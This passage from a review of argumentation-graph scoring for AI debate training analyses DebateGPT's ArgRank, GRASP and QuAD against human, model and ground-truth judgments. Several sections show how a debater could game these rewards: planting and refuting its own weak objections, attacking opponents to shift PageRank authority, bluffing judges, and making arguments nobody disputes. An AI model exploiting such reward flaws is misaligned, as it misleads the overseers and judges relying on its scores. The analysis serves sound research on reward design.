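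Mossakowski and Neuhaus also designed rules that settle on every graph with attack and support, but Potyka shows that they do this by keeping strengths close to the base scores. One of these rules can never move an argument's strength by more than 0.25, so it could not fully reject even a very bad claim. Potyka instead updates the strengths in much smaller steps, which made both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy settle in the example without this limit, though no proof covers every graph. Loops may add little computing time in practice. The rules that Amgoud and colleagues designed for graphs where arguments can attack other attacks settled in fewer than 20 rounds, even on large graphs. A unique answer can still be a bad one, particularly if the loop consists of arguments that support each other.

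### The power to set base scores

Giving better arguments higher base scores can correct the wrong result that equal scores produce on the bridge. If only b1's base score changes, it has to exceed two thirds before DF-QuAD puts the root claim below 0.5. Lowering a3's base score to less than 0.375 also works. Either change requires someone to judge that the crack matters more than the load test, which is most of what the debate was supposed to settle.

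Libman and colleagues show how far this power extends. They study the inverse problem, which starts from the strengths someone wants and asks which base scores would produce them. For the h-categorizer, the answer is a simple formula:

τ(a) = x(a) × (1 + Σ x(b)),

where x(a) is the wanted strength of a and the sum runs over the wanted strengths of its attackers. If a result is above 1, it is not a valid base score, but multiplying all the wanted strengths by the same small enough factor solves the problem. This keeps their order and even their ratios. So for any attack-only graph and any ranking of its arguments, some set of base scores produces that ranking. The same holds for the max-based and card-based rules.

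Suppose we ignore a3 and want Bob to win the bridge debate, with a strength of 0.8 for each of his arguments and 0.1 for each of Alice's. The formula gives base scores of 0.8 for b2, 0.88 for b1 and 0.18 for both a1 and a2. If we want Alice to win by the same margin, it gives 0.1 for b2, 0.18 for b1 and 0.88 for both a1 and a2. Either side can win with the same attacks, depending on the base scores.

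Kampik and colleagues extended the problem to graphs with support. They generated graphs of roughly 60 to 100 arguments in layers, with random base scores and random arrows from each layer to the next, then searched for base scores that would rank the last layer's arguments in a chosen order. When the search could change every base score, it succeeded in 99–100% of graphs under DF-QuAD. This is unsurprising, because setting everything outside the last layer to 0 leaves that layer's base scores to decide the order. When the search could change only the middle layers, it succeeded in 24–87% of graphs, depending on their shape, and when it could change only the first layer, it almost always failed. The pattern suggests that base scores matter most close to the root claim, although a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists.

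Libman and colleagues suggest using the inverse problem to infer how strong people found the arguments before a debate (the base scores) from how strong they find them afterwards. The inference is possible because each achievable set of strengths comes from exactly one set of base scores, but it assumes that people reason roughly as the rule does. For the h-categorizer and the max-based rule, small changes in base scores cause only small changes in strength, so slightly noisy base scores would not change the reward much.

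In debate training, though, a graph can correct a judge's mistakes only if its base scores aren't fitted to that judge's verdicts. If the judge falls for a bluff, some set of base scores will reproduce the wrong verdict, and the semantics will then turn the mistake into precise argument strengths.

Researchers have suggested several ways to set base scores. Rago and colleagues mention the authority of the source, the credibility of the premises and the importance of a goal. Amgoud and colleagues add how certainly a conclusion follows from its premises. When one model plays both debaters, every utterance has the same source, and assessing premises or inferences again requires a judge, although one with a narrower task. Sukpanichnant, Rapberger and Toni's *PeerArg* (2024) turns peer reviews into graphs to predict whether a paper will be accepted, and both the base scores and the rule are design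 choices. One variant beat a language model that predicted the decision directly from the reviews, but only with a particular combination of settings. The team could compare settings because it knew which papers had been accepted, whereas debate training usually lacks known outcomes.

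## PageRank on arguments: ArgRank and DebateGPT

The third family of scoring rules uses centrality, a measure of a node's importance that depends only on the links in the network. These rules don't need the base scores that can decide the winner under a gradual semantics. Bricman and colleagues scored debates with PageRank, the best-known centrality measure, and then trained a language model, DebateGPT, to raise its own score.

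### How PageRank works

PageRank treats a link from one web page to another as a recommendation, which counts for more if the recommending page is itself important. With N pages, the score of page d is

p(d) = (1 − α) / N + α × Σ p(e) / L(e),

where the sum runs over the pages e that link to d, L(e) is the number of links on page e, and α is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page gets a small equal share to begin with, and passes on 85% of its score in equal parts along its links. The scores add up to 1. We can also think of p(d) as the share of time a person would spend on page d if they kept clicking on random links but jumped to a random page 15% of the time.

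Suppose page X links to Y and Z, Y links only to Z, and Z links only to X. The PageRank scores are 0.388 for X, 0.215 for Y and 0.397 for Z. X and Y have one incoming link each, but X scores almost twice as much because Z has a high score and links only to X, while X splits its contribution equally between Y and Z.

The usual way to compute the scores is to start with equal ones and apply the formula repeatedly. Because α is below 1, this always converges to the same scores, even if the graph has loops. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy don't have that guarantee. But PageRank has no links that lower a score, so applying it to a debate requires some way to represent attacks.

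### Arguments that other arguments reuse

*"PageRank" for Argument Relevance* (Wachsmuth, Stein and Ajjour, 2017) proposes a way for search engines to find the most relevant arguments on a controversial topic. In its graph, an argument has a conclusion and usually one or more premises, and it gains a link whenever another argument uses its conclusion as a premise. The graph leaves out attacks. In the debate about the death penalty, an argument concluding that human life is valuable would score highly because many other arguments use that conclusion as a premise.

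The score of a conclusion c is

s(c) = (1 − α) × g(c) + α × Σ s(cᵢ) / |Pᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the conclusions cᵢ that other arguments draw from c, and |Pᵢ| is the number of premises in each of those arguments. The starting share g(c) would come from the ordinary PageRank of the web page that contains c, but in the experiment all statements had the same share. The score of a whole argument then depends on the scores of its premises. The rule never considers what an argument says or whether its conclusion follows.

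Wachsmuth and colleagues avoided errors from argument mining by using the Argument Web, a database of arguments that people had already marked up. They merged its 57 collections into a graph of 31,080 statements and 17,877 arguments. They then chose 32 conclusions with 110 arguments for or against them, and asked seven experts to rank each conclusion's arguments by how much they contributed to accepting or rejecting it.

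They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. PageRank averaged 0.28 when an argument's score was the sum of its premises' scores. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.36. Counting premises scored 0.19, and counting how often the premises appeared in the graph scored 0.10. The PageRank result is impressive for a method that ignores content, but the test covered only 32 conclusions.

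The number of premises may explain much of it. When an argument's score was the average of its premises' scores instead of the sum, τ fell to 0.02, although the two methods differ only for arguments with more than one premise, which were just 17 of the 110. Simply counting premises gave an overall τ of 0.19, even though it couldn't rank anything for 22 of the 32 conclusions, where all the arguments had the same number. That implies an average of about 0.6 on the other ten. In one case, an argument that strawberries make the best breakfast moved to the top partly because the name and job of the nutritionist it quoted were split into separate premises.

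Wachsmuth and colleagues argue that the measure is objective because authors can't control who reuses their conclusions. This is roughly true on the web, although they mention link farms, which are groups of pages that link to each other to raise their rank. To prevent manipulation, they suggest ignoring links within a single web page. In a debate, however, each debater writes half of the transcript and can refer to its own points as often as it likes. Wachsmuth and colleagues also distinguish relevance from acceptability, since an argument can be relevant to a discussion even if few people accept it. A reward for debaters would need to measure something closer to acceptability.

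### From a transcript to a rating for each side

ArgRank, the method that Bricman and colleagues developed, has no connection with the benchmark by Wachsmuth's team, which happens to be called Webis-ArgRank-17. It adds attacks and works as follows:

1. Make every utterance a node.
2. For every ordered pair of utterances, ask a natural language inference model how strongly the first supports the second, from 0 for a full attack to 1 for full support.
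3. Run PageRank on the resulting graph, using these numbers as weights on the links.
4. Average the scores of each party's utterances, and rescale the averages so that they add up to 1.

The inference model gives each pair three raw scores, for entailment, contradiction and a neutral relation. ArgRank uses only the entailment score e and the contradiction score c, and computes the weight as exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(c)), which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal.

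Bricman and colleagues treat 0.5 as the weight for unrelated utterances, but they leave out the neutral score, so unrelated utterances can get almost any weight. Suppose the raw scores are 4 for neutral, −1 for entailment and −3 for contradiction. The model gives a probability above 99% that the utterances are unrelated, but the weight is 0.88, which ArgRank treats as strong support. The inference models also failed the team's own test of whether they could tell valid inferences from fallacies.

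Averaging stops a party from raising its rating just by speaking more often, because an extra utterance helps only if it scores better than the party's existing ones or improves their scores. ArgRank also weighs every pair of utterances in both directions, so earlier utterances can count against the last one, whereas the final speaker automatically escapes attack when arguments can attack only earlier ones. But an earlier utterance can contradict the last one only by chance, because its author hadn't heard the last one yet.

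### The case for coherence

Bricman and colleagues base the method on the idea that a position is reasonable if it withstands attempts to undermine it. A logician would instead derive conclusions from premises that everyone accepts, but people who argue about ethics or politics rarely share such premises. Bricman and colleagues see an immediate problem with their standard, because an opponent could win by denying everything the other side says.

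Their solution draws on coherentism, the philosophical view that beliefs are justified by fitting together rather than by resting on a foundation of certainties. An opponent must offer a position that is coherent and can withstand counterattacks. Statements can support each other directly or by contradicting the same opposing statement. A network of statements also still holds if one becomes outdated and is removed, whereas a logical proof may fail without one of its premises.

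A set of beliefs can fit together and still have nothing to do with the world. Bricman and colleagues cite the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who requires beliefs to cohere with observations as well as with each other. In the training debates, statements that belong to neither party, called facts, serve as observations. They are added to the graph as extra nodes, so that a party can gain support from them or conflict with them.

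PageRank appealed to them because it could combine all these relations, including indirect ones, into graded scores. But the case for coherence doesn't depend on PageRank, and several of its consequences for debaters conflict with the project's aims.

### What an attack does

With weights on the links, the score of an utterance v in a graph of n nodes is

p(v) = (1 − α) / n + α × Σ p(u) × w(u, v) / W(u),

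where w(u, v) is the weight from u to v and W(u) is the sum of all the weights from u. The code of NetworkX, the software library that DebateGPT's argument graphs are built to work with, confirms this division by W(u) and uses 0.85 as the default for α.

An attack with a weight of 0 adds nothing to its target's score and doesn't reduce what the target gets from other utterances. Even an utterance that every other one contradicts keeps a score of 0.15 / n. A different rule could record support and attack separately and let attacks lower a score, but the result would no longer be ordinary PageRank.

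Dividing by W(u) means that an utterance always passes on the same share of its score, and the weights determine only where that share goes. Suppose Alice and Bob have each made two utterances, and one of Bob's is neutral towards the other three. A third of the score it passes on goes to his other utterance, and two thirds go to Alice's. If it instead fully contradicts both of Alice's, all of that score goes to Bob's other utterance. Attacking an opponent's utterances therefore shifts score to the debater's own, even when the attack gives no reason to believe them.

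Since only the proportions matter, an utterance that gives all others a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as one that gives all others 0.9. If all the weights are 0, NetworkX by default treats the utterance as linking equally to every node, so contradicting everyone has the same effect as supporting everyone.

We can apply ArgRank to the bridge debate by giving each attack a weight of 0, Alice's supporting argument 1, and every other ordered pair 0.5. A real inference model would produce less tidy numbers and probably find some contradictions in both directions.

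| | Before a3 | After a3 |
|---|---|---|
| b2 (the serial number matches) | 0.299 | 0.212 |
| a2 (the report concerned another bridge) | 0.210 | 0.165 |
| b1 (inspectors found a crack) | 0.237 | 0.175 |
| a3 (the bridge passed a load test) | – | 0.232 |
| a1 (the bridge is safe) | 0.254 | 0.216 |
| Alice's rating | 0.464 | 0.514 |
| Bob's rating | 0.536 | 0.486 |

Adding a3 lowers individual scores because the same total is split among more utterances. Bob leads until then, but the load test gives Alice a narrow win, as it did for her root claim under DF-QuAD.

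Bob's reply b2 attacks a2, which oddly raises the final score of the root claim, a1, to 0.216, from the 0.207 it would have if b2 were neutral towards a2. This happens because part of the authority b2 doesn't pass to a2 goes to a1. Under Dung's semantics or a gradual one, refuting a2 strengthens b1 and so weakens a1. Under PageRank, the attack also strengthens b1, but b1 already passes nothing to a1, so it can't lower a1's score any further. Bob's rating still rises from 0.469 to 0.486, mostly because a2 loses authority.

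The rule also works poorly when both positions are coherent. Suppose all of Alice's utterances fully support one another and fully contradict all of Bob's, and his do the same. No authority passes between the two sides, so every utterance ends with a score of 1/n and the debate is a tie, whatever the topic.

Adding facts, which was meant to help in such cases, may not break the tie. For example, ten facts might fully support Bob's utterances and each other, and contradict everything Alice says. If Bob's utterances fully support the facts in return and Alice's fully contradict them, the result is still a tie. Bob and the facts form one closed group, Alice forms another, and every node again has a score of 1/n. Alice therefore isn't penalized for contradicting every fact, as long as she does so consistently.

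Bob does gain an advantage if the facts support him while his own utterances are neutral towards them, because he gives the facts less authority than he gets back. But with three utterances on each side and a single fact, his rating rises to only 0.523. Real weights would rarely be exactly 0 or 1, but these cases suggest that facts can have surprisingly little influence on the reward.

### How DebateGPT learned

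Training began with randomly generated debate set-ups. Each specified the number of parties, rounds and facts, and how much weight each party gave to its own rating and to the others' ratings. A plain-text header described the set-up to the model. A single model then wrote every party's utterances, and ArgRank rated the parties.

Each party's reward was a weighted sum of the ratings. The weight on its own rating came from a normal distribution with a mean of 1, and the weight on any other party's rating came from one with a mean of 0. In an example from Bricman and colleagues, a party has a rating of 0.8 and its opponent 0.2, and the weights are 1.1 and −0.3, so the party's reward is 1.1 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.82. With three or more parties, such rewards could encourage alliances, since a party might gain from another's success.

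If a text failed simple checks of its form, its reward became 0. The checks were meant to keep the language well formed, but with random weights, a well-formed text can earn less than 0. Under the weights in the example, a party with a rating of r earns 1.4r − 0.3, which is negative when r is below about 0.21. A party with a rating that low would earn more by writing something malformed. How often this could have happened depends on how far apart the ratings were, and in the bridge debate they were nearly equal.

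Training then made utterances from highly rewarded parties more likely, and the updated model generated new debates to replace the old ones. Bricman and colleagues hoped this would produce an arms race. A few utterances would by chance show slightly better reasoning, training would make that reasoning more common, and the model would then face opponents that reasoned equally well. They acknowledged that a model trained only against its latest version might forget how to beat earlier, simpler versions.

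They expected DebateGPT to argue like a lawyer for whichever party it was playing. They weren't especially worried about deception, because they were relying on some positions being easier to defend than others. This resembles the original hope for debate training, except that a formula replaces the human judge.

ArgRank scores each utterance, but training rewarded each party as a whole. In the bridge debate, Alice's three utterances would all earn a reward based on her rating of 0.514, even though a2, her false statement about the report, has the lowest score of the five utterances and the load test has the highest. Training on party ratings discards this difference, so it has the same credit assignment problem as an outcome reward.

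### Results

To test ArgRank, Bricman and colleagues needed written debates with verdicts from human judges. They found no suitable collection, so they used ChatGPT to create 35 two-party debates of about five rounds each. Three team members who had not helped produce the debates decided who won each one, without formal guidelines, and the majority verdict counted as correct.

ArgRank agreed with that verdict in 54% of the debates, presumably 19 of the 35. Random guessing would do at least as well about 37% of the time. The result gives no evidence of a relationship with human verdicts, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest one, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 70%.

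A more traditional method agreed with the human verdicts in 80% of the debates. It used ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments from premises and inference rules and uses preferences among them to decide which attacks succeed. The team translated each debate's arguments into ASPIC+ by hand and then checked which side's main claim was in the grounded extension.

Part of that success is due to the judgment of the person who encoded the debates. Suppose one argument relies on a BBC forecast of sunshine in London and another on a CNN forecast of rain. They attack each other, and grounded semantics alone would accept neither. If the encoder adds that the BBC is more trustworthy, the first argument wins. Bricman and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences often come from outside the debate and reflect the encoder's beliefs about the world. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Dung's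 semantics would reach 80% on an automatically drawn graph.

The debates may also have been a hard test for ArgRank. The team asked ChatGPT to make one party blatantly contradict itself, which would have made the winner easier to identify, but ChatGPT kept avoiding this. When both sides are coherent, a rule that rewards coherence gives them similar ratings, and small errors in the weights can then determine the winner. Debate training is likely to have the same problem, because capable language models rarely contradict themselves so openly.

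To test DebateGPT, the team had the final model debate the version from before debate training. Average ratings from self-play could not show progress because the ratings in a debate always add up to 1. The trained version won 59% of 64 six-round debates. The winner was the debater with the higher ArgRank rating, the same measure that had supplied the training reward.

If 59% stands for 38 wins, an untrained model would do at least this well by luck about 8% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 47% to 71%, so the result isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. A larger sample would show whether the model had learned to raise its ArgRank rating, but not how people would judge its arguments.

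Bricman and colleagues also held debates between the four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, with 16 debates for each pair. They reported Elo ratings, which use past results to estimate how likely one player is to beat another. The largest model had a rating of 1,242 and the smallest 770, which implies that the largest would win 94% of their debates. ArgRank therefore seems to respond to something that improves with size, perhaps only the ability to write sentences that fit together. But ratings didn't rise consistently with size, since the second-smallest model had 1,066 and the second-largest 922.

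### Winning and truth

The project's larger aim was to automate the search for truth, and Bricman and colleagues examine at length whether debate could do this even with perfect engineering and unlimited computing power. They propose that a claim is true exactly when no coherent challenge to it exists. If someone says their keys are on the ledge, the only coherent challenge would be a ledge without keys, so looking at the ledge is the same as searching for a challenge.

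The proposal holds that a true claim faces no coherent challenge and that every false claim faces one. They consider the first part of what a coherent challenge means. The second is harder to establish, and they show that it amounts to the principle of sufficient reason, the philosophical doctrine that every fact has an explanation. Possible exceptions include free choices, random quantum events and mathematical statements such as the axiom of choice, which may be true or false without anyone being able to prove it. They conclude, "with some regret", that no machine could deliver certain knowledge this way, though they think the attempt is worthwhile.

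Even if the principle holds, it applies to an exhaustive search for challenges, including ones that require looking at the world. ArgRank uses only the utterances in one transcript and whatever facts the set-up supplies. In the bridge debate, the decisive challenge to Alice's claim is a crack in the steel, but the utterance that reports it gets the second-lowest score.

After Bricman and colleagues announced the work online in July 2023, one reader objected that winning an argument could easily become disconnected from finding the truth, in people as well as in AIs. When Bricman asked whether the worry was about deception, the reader thought that wasn't quite the right word, because a model could sincerely search for good arguments while its search gradually adapted to whatever else the scoring rule rewarded. Neither of the project's main tests could have detected this, but Kenton and colleagues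 could because their mathematics problems had known answers.

Bricman and colleagues had suggested one way to bring truth into the reward. A technique by Burns and colleagues estimates from a language model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true, which may differ from what it writes. The team proposed adapting this technique to judge whether two statements are compatible, instead of using an inference model trained to imitate human labels. The weights would then reflect what the language model had learned about the world, including any mistakes.

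In reply to the same reader, Bricman agreed that the preliminary results were poor. By then, Bricman preferred to drop ArgRank, have a program encode each debate for traditional argumentation methods, and train the model on the winning parties' utterances. The program would have to supply the preferences that the team had set by hand in its 35 debates.

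## Do graph scores track judges, people or truth?

ArgRank picked the same winner as human judges in 54% of debates, which is hardly better than guessing. Such a mismatch is hard to interpret because the score could be noise, it could measure something people overlook, or the judges could have been persuaded by the weaker side. The interpretation depends on what we want a graph score to match, which might be another model's score for the same debate, the debate's effect on an audience, or the true answer to the question. Researchers have tested all three, mostly in separate studies with different rules.

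### Agreement between models

The best evidence on consistency comes from GRASP, a gradual rule by Misra and colleagues. When several language models judge the same debate by ranking its arguments from strongest to weakest, their rankings differ a lot. So Misra and colleagues asked the models only how strongly one given argument attacks another, and used a formula to rank the arguments.

Write w(b, a) for the strength of the attack from b on a, between 0 and 1, and d(c, a) for how much c defends a. Then

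s(a) = (1 + β × Σ d(c, a) × s(c)) / (1 + α × Σ w(b, a) × s(b)),

where the upper sum runs over a's defenders and the lower one over its attackers. By default, c defends a by attacking one of a's attackers, so d(c, a) is the sum of w(c, b) × w(b, a) over every b in between. With α at 1 and β at 0, this is the h-categorizer with weighted attacks, and a higher β adds a bonus for having defenders. Support arrows play no part in the default version. All strengths start at 1, and a program applies the formula repeatedly, each time moving every strength 90% of the way to its new value. The default settings are α = 1 and β = 0.6.

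Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths settle on a single set of values if α is at most 1/(4‖W‖) and β is at most 1/(4‖D‖), where ‖W‖ is the largest total weight of attacks on any one argument and ‖D‖ is the same for defences. Within these limits, each application of the formula shrinks the gap between any two sets of strengths by at least a quarter, so every starting point between 0 and 2 leads to the same final strengths. The default settings far exceed the limits. In a debate about police searches, ten arguments attacked the same target with an average weight of 0.42, so α would have had to be below 0.06. Strengths can still settle outside the limits, however, and in a separate test they settled on every synthetic graph.

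For the main experiment, five language models wrote arguments on 50 motions, such as whether to abolish the minimum wage. Fifty of the debates each contained 40 independently written arguments. In each of the other 250, one model argued both sides in turn and produced 20 arguments. Six different models acted as judges, including GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each judge scored every ordered pair of arguments, which takes 1,560 questions for 40 arguments, and each judge's scores produced one GRASP ranking. For comparison, the judges also ranked the arguments directly.

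The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between two judges' direct rankings was 0.34 on the independent arguments and 0.31 on the turn-by-turn debates. For GRASP rankings, it was 0.62 and 0.63. So two judges ordered about two thirds of the pairs alike when they ranked directly, and about 81% when the formula produced the rankings. In the debate about police searches, GRASP ranked one argument first for five judges and second for the sixth, while direct rankings put it anywhere from 5th to 20th.

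When Misra and colleagues gave the judges clearer instructions, explaining the property that GRASP measures and asking them to rank directly by it, τ rose slightly to 0.39 on the independent arguments but fell to 0.06 on the turn-by-turn debates.

Most of the improvement seems to come from asking many small questions and adding up the answers, rather than from the semantics. GRASP rankings had a correlation of about −0.96 with the total weight of attacks on each argument, so they were close to a list sorted by how little attack each argument receives. One variant followed that list almost exactly, and its τ between judges was still about 0.60. A single direct ranking can't average out its errors in this way, so a fairer comparison would have given the direct judges a similar number of attempts. The gain was also smaller for the top-ranked arguments, where it might matter most. The average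 overlap between two judges' top three rose only from 0.39 to 0.51 on the independent arguments and from 0.41 to 0.49 in the turn-by-turn debates.

GRASP rankings can also agree on an odd choice across judges. One argument for giving young people's votes more weight was that blockchain platforms could run such an election securely. GRASP ranked it in the top three of 40 under every judge, while the direct rankings put it between 17th and 39th. Few of the other arguments strongly contradict it, probably because it has so little to do with whether young people's votes should count for more. A debater trained on this score could learn to make arguments that nobody would bother to dispute.

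### Planting an objection

Misra and colleagues list reward models among the possible future uses of GRASP. The bridge debate shows one way a debater could exploit such a reward. The table gives our own calculation, which applies the rule to the three attacks in that debate, each with a weight of 1, at the default settings.

| Argument | Strength of attackers | Strength of defenders | GRASP score |
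|---|---|---|---|
| b1 (inspectors found a crack) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 / 1.5 = 1.067 |
| b2 (the serial number matches) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a3 (the bridge passed a load test) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a1 (the bridge is safe) | 1.067 | 0.5 | 1.3 / 2.067 = 0.629 |
| a2 (the report concerned another bridge) | 1 | 0 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |

Much of this ranking is sensible. The crack comes first, Alice's false statement comes last, and the root claim is well below both of Bob's utterances. But b1, which has an attacker, scores higher than b2, which has none. This breaks one of Misra and colleagues' conditions for a good ranking, that an argument without attackers should not rank below one with attackers. In their test on synthetic graphs, GRASP broke only 0.3% of all such conditions.

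The result is defensible when an opponent picks the challenge, because we can reasonably trust a claim that survives it more than an untested claim. But a debater can also raise a weak objection to its own claim and then refute it, in the familiar form "some may say that..., but...". If the graph contains an arrow for each step, refuting this straw man raises the claim's score from 1 to 1.067.

A single refutation produces only a small gain, and only if it is strong. At the default settings, the claim ends up above 1 only if the attack on the planted objection has a weight above about 0.88, which may be why the problem was so rare in the synthetic test. However, the weights of several refutations add up. If Bob made the point in b2 three times in different words, and each version became its own argument, b1 would rise from 1.067 to 2.24. Lowering β to 0.25 barely changed the agreement between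 judges and removes the gain from a single refutation, but two refutations of full weight would still lift a claim to 1.125.

A simple repair would be to ignore attacks between utterances by the same debater. This would stop a debater from planting objections, but Bob could still refute Alice's weakest objection over and over.

### Scoring the graph and reading the debate

The GRASP experiment compares judges with each other, but a graph score can also be compared with the judgment a model forms by simply reading the debate. GRASP's rankings mostly don't resemble these direct rankings. GRASP rankings were nearly the same as a ranking by the total attack on each argument, and direct rankings had almost no correlation with total attack, so GRASP and direct rankings can't have had much in common.

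Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, studied this more directly with QuAD, the forerunner of DF-QuAD. They used 19 small debates from an online encyclopedia of pros and cons and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, all of which people had already turned into graphs. They scored each graph with QuAD, setting every base score to 0.5. They then gave four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, only the numbered arguments and asked them to rank these by logical strength and by how they attacked or supported one another.

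With a plain prompt, the average τ between the models' rankings and QuAD's was 0.09 on the encyclopedia debates and 0.08 on the play. The best prompt, which included three worked examples that listed all the arrows before ranking, raised τ to 0.42 and 0.26. The prompts that helped the models find the arrows also brought their rankings closer to QuAD's. Agreement was lower for the two long acts of the play, with 39 and 33 arguments, than for the short one with 11.

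The models also relied on the order of the conversation. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing any arrows, which leaves every QuAD score the same. With the best prompt, Llama 3's τ fell from 0.40 to 0.30 on the encyclopedia debates and from 0.25 to 0.14 on the play. These models are now old, and current ones would probably find more of the arrows.

The study treats QuAD as the correct answer, so a low τ counts against the models. We can't assume QuAD is correct when using it as a debate reward. With equal base scores, its successor DF-QuAD made the false root claim the strongest argument in the bridge debate, and a judge who disagreed with that ranking would be right. Sanayei and colleagues chose QuAD partly because they read an earlier experiment as showing that its principles are close to how people judge the strength of arguments. This is a claim about human judgment,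 and other studies have tested it on whole debates.

### Predicting what persuades people

Misra and colleagues tested GRASP scores on 6,967 online debates in which readers had voted for the more convincing side. They predicted that the side whose arguments had the higher total score would win. This was right in 49.3% of the 5,717 debates they kept for the final test. Always picking the side against the motion would have been right in 59% of the full set. The correlation between the difference in scores and the vote margin was −0.009. Other rules that use only the attacks, including a count of attackers, did about as badly.

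They take this as evidence that GRASP measures something other than persuasion, as they intended it to. But a badly drawn graph would have produced the same result. The attack weights in this test came from RoBERTa, an older inference model, rather than from the six judges. Bricman and colleagues found that models of that kind were near chance at telling valid arguments from fallacies. Adding up scores is also a crude way to pick a winner. In the bridge debate, Alice would win by 2.13 to 2.07 because she made three utterances and Bob made two, even though her average is much lower.

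*Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks* (Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and García-Fornes, 2022) used graphs drawn by people, so any poor results are harder to blame on bad arrows. The graphs covered 29 debates from a university tournament in Catalan, each scored by a jury. The team merged passages from the same line of reasoning into one argument and treated conflicts between these arguments as attacks. Then they applied Dung's preferred semantics and named the side with more accepted arguments as the winner. They also tried naive semantics, which accepts any largest possible set of arguments that don't attack each other, even if the set leaves outside attacks unanswered.

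Neither preferred semantics (F1 score of 0.53) nor naive semantics (0.48) did better on its own than random guessing (0.55). A method that used naive semantics to select sets of arguments, then trained a neural network on their wording, scored 0.64. The same network with preferred semantics, which is stricter, scored only 0.52. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training data, since naive semantics produced 471 sets from the 29 debates and preferred semantics only 32. If so, naive semantics helped mainly by supplying more examples. With six debates in each test and three runs, none of these differences is reliable.

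A fixed rule may be the wrong tool for predicting persuasion. In *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, Pireaud, David and colleagues learned parts of the rule from data. They used 600 debates from an earlier study of how persuasive GPT-4 is, in which participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5 before and after debating it. A language model split each debate into an average of 27 units and drew the arrows between them. Models also rated every unit and arrow on qualities such as clarity and on persuasive strategies such as emotional appeal.

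In their graph, the statement under debate is a node whose base score is the participant's opinion beforehand, rescaled between 0 and 1. Its final strength is that person's predicted opinion afterwards. Training adjusts how much each rating counts and how attacks and supports combine. The team tried 324 trainable designs and 108 fixed ones.

The main test was to predict whether a participant had moved between being against, neutral and in favour. Always predicting no change was right in 61.1% of the 90 test debates. The best fixed rule and the best language model that read only the transcript both reached 64.4%. Two experts averaged 62% on 25 of the debates. The best learned rule reached 72.2%, which is ten more correct predictions than always predicting no change.

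The evidence that this is progress is thin. The p-value was 0.064, just above the usual threshold for significance. The 72.2% is also the best result from well over a thousand training runs, and when Pireaud and colleagues retrained the winning design from ten random starting points, it averaged 65.0%. The learned rules did not significantly beat always guessing the most common answer when predicting the direction or size of the change. A fixed rule with just one rating per unit and one per arrow, chosen from 70 combinations, scored 71.1% on the first task, so it is unclear how much the learning contributed.

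Even a rule that predicted persuasion perfectly would be a strange reward for debate training. The judge's verdict already rewards persuasion, which led debaters in the DeepMind experiment to write in capitals and call flaws "catastrophic". A rule that scored emotional appeals by how well they persuade would teach debaters to make them.

### Scoring claims with known answers

Claims known to be true or false allow a direct test of whether a graph score tracks truth. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) introduced the method that the group later turned into a training reward. A language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 100%. These ratings become the arguments' base scores, DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and a claim with a strength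 above 0.5 counts as true. In a larger version, the model also writes one argument supporting and one attacking each of the first two arguments.

The claims came from three sets of questions, which covered common misconceptions, facts that take several steps to work out, and medicine. Each set had 500 claims, half of them true. The team ran seven models on all three sets and GPT-4o on only the medical one. The table gives our averages over the 22 combinations of model and question set.

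| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the claim is true | 67.3% |
| Ask it to reason step by step first | 68.9% |
| Ask for its confidence in the claim | 66.4% |
| Graph with two arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 61.0% |
| Graph with six arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 62.2% |
| Graph with two arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence | 66.7% |
| Graph with six arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence | 66.0% |

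When the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, the graph is more accurate than chance but less accurate than asking the model directly. With two arguments, it was less accurate than the direct question in 21 of the 22 combinations. For GPT-4o, the direct question was right 85% of the time, compared with 74% for the small graph and 76% for the large one. Starting the claim at the model's own confidence recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the graph then adds only about a third of a percentage point over that confidence alone.

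The semantics adds very little to the ratings in the small graph. With one supporter, one attacker and a base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.5 plus half the difference between the two ratings, so the claim counts as true whenever the supporter's rating is higher. In the paper's example, the supporter of the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works has a rating of 0.85 and the attacker 0.70. With a base score of 0.5, the claim's strength would be 0.575. All the information about truth comes from the ratings, which the model gives after being prompted to consider how correct and truthful each argument is.

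Freedman and colleagues cared less about accuracy than about producing answers that a person could inspect and contest. In one example, a true claim came out as false because a faulty argument against it was rated 0.9, and lowering that rating to 0.5 corrected the answer. They also prove that in tree-shaped graphs like theirs, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim under DF-QuAD. For a debater, this would mean that improving an utterance can't hurt its own position. That guarantee doesn't hold when an argument affects the root claim along several paths.

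Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model rates arguments poorly when it sees them one at a time. To improve the ratings, *ART* (Adaptive Reasoning Trees) has a judge model compare every argument supporting a claim with every argument attacking it and pick the more persuasive one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests, turns the results into a score θ for each argument, under which a beats b with probability θ(a) / (θ(a) + θ(b)). Each argument's base score is the average of this score and its own rating, and a rule in the style of DF-QuAD computes the final scores from the base scores.

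With Llama 3.3 70B as writer and judge, adding the comparisons raised average accuracy over the same three question sets from 68.2% with the ratings alone to 74.7%. But the same model was right 79.5% of the time when it answered the questions directly.

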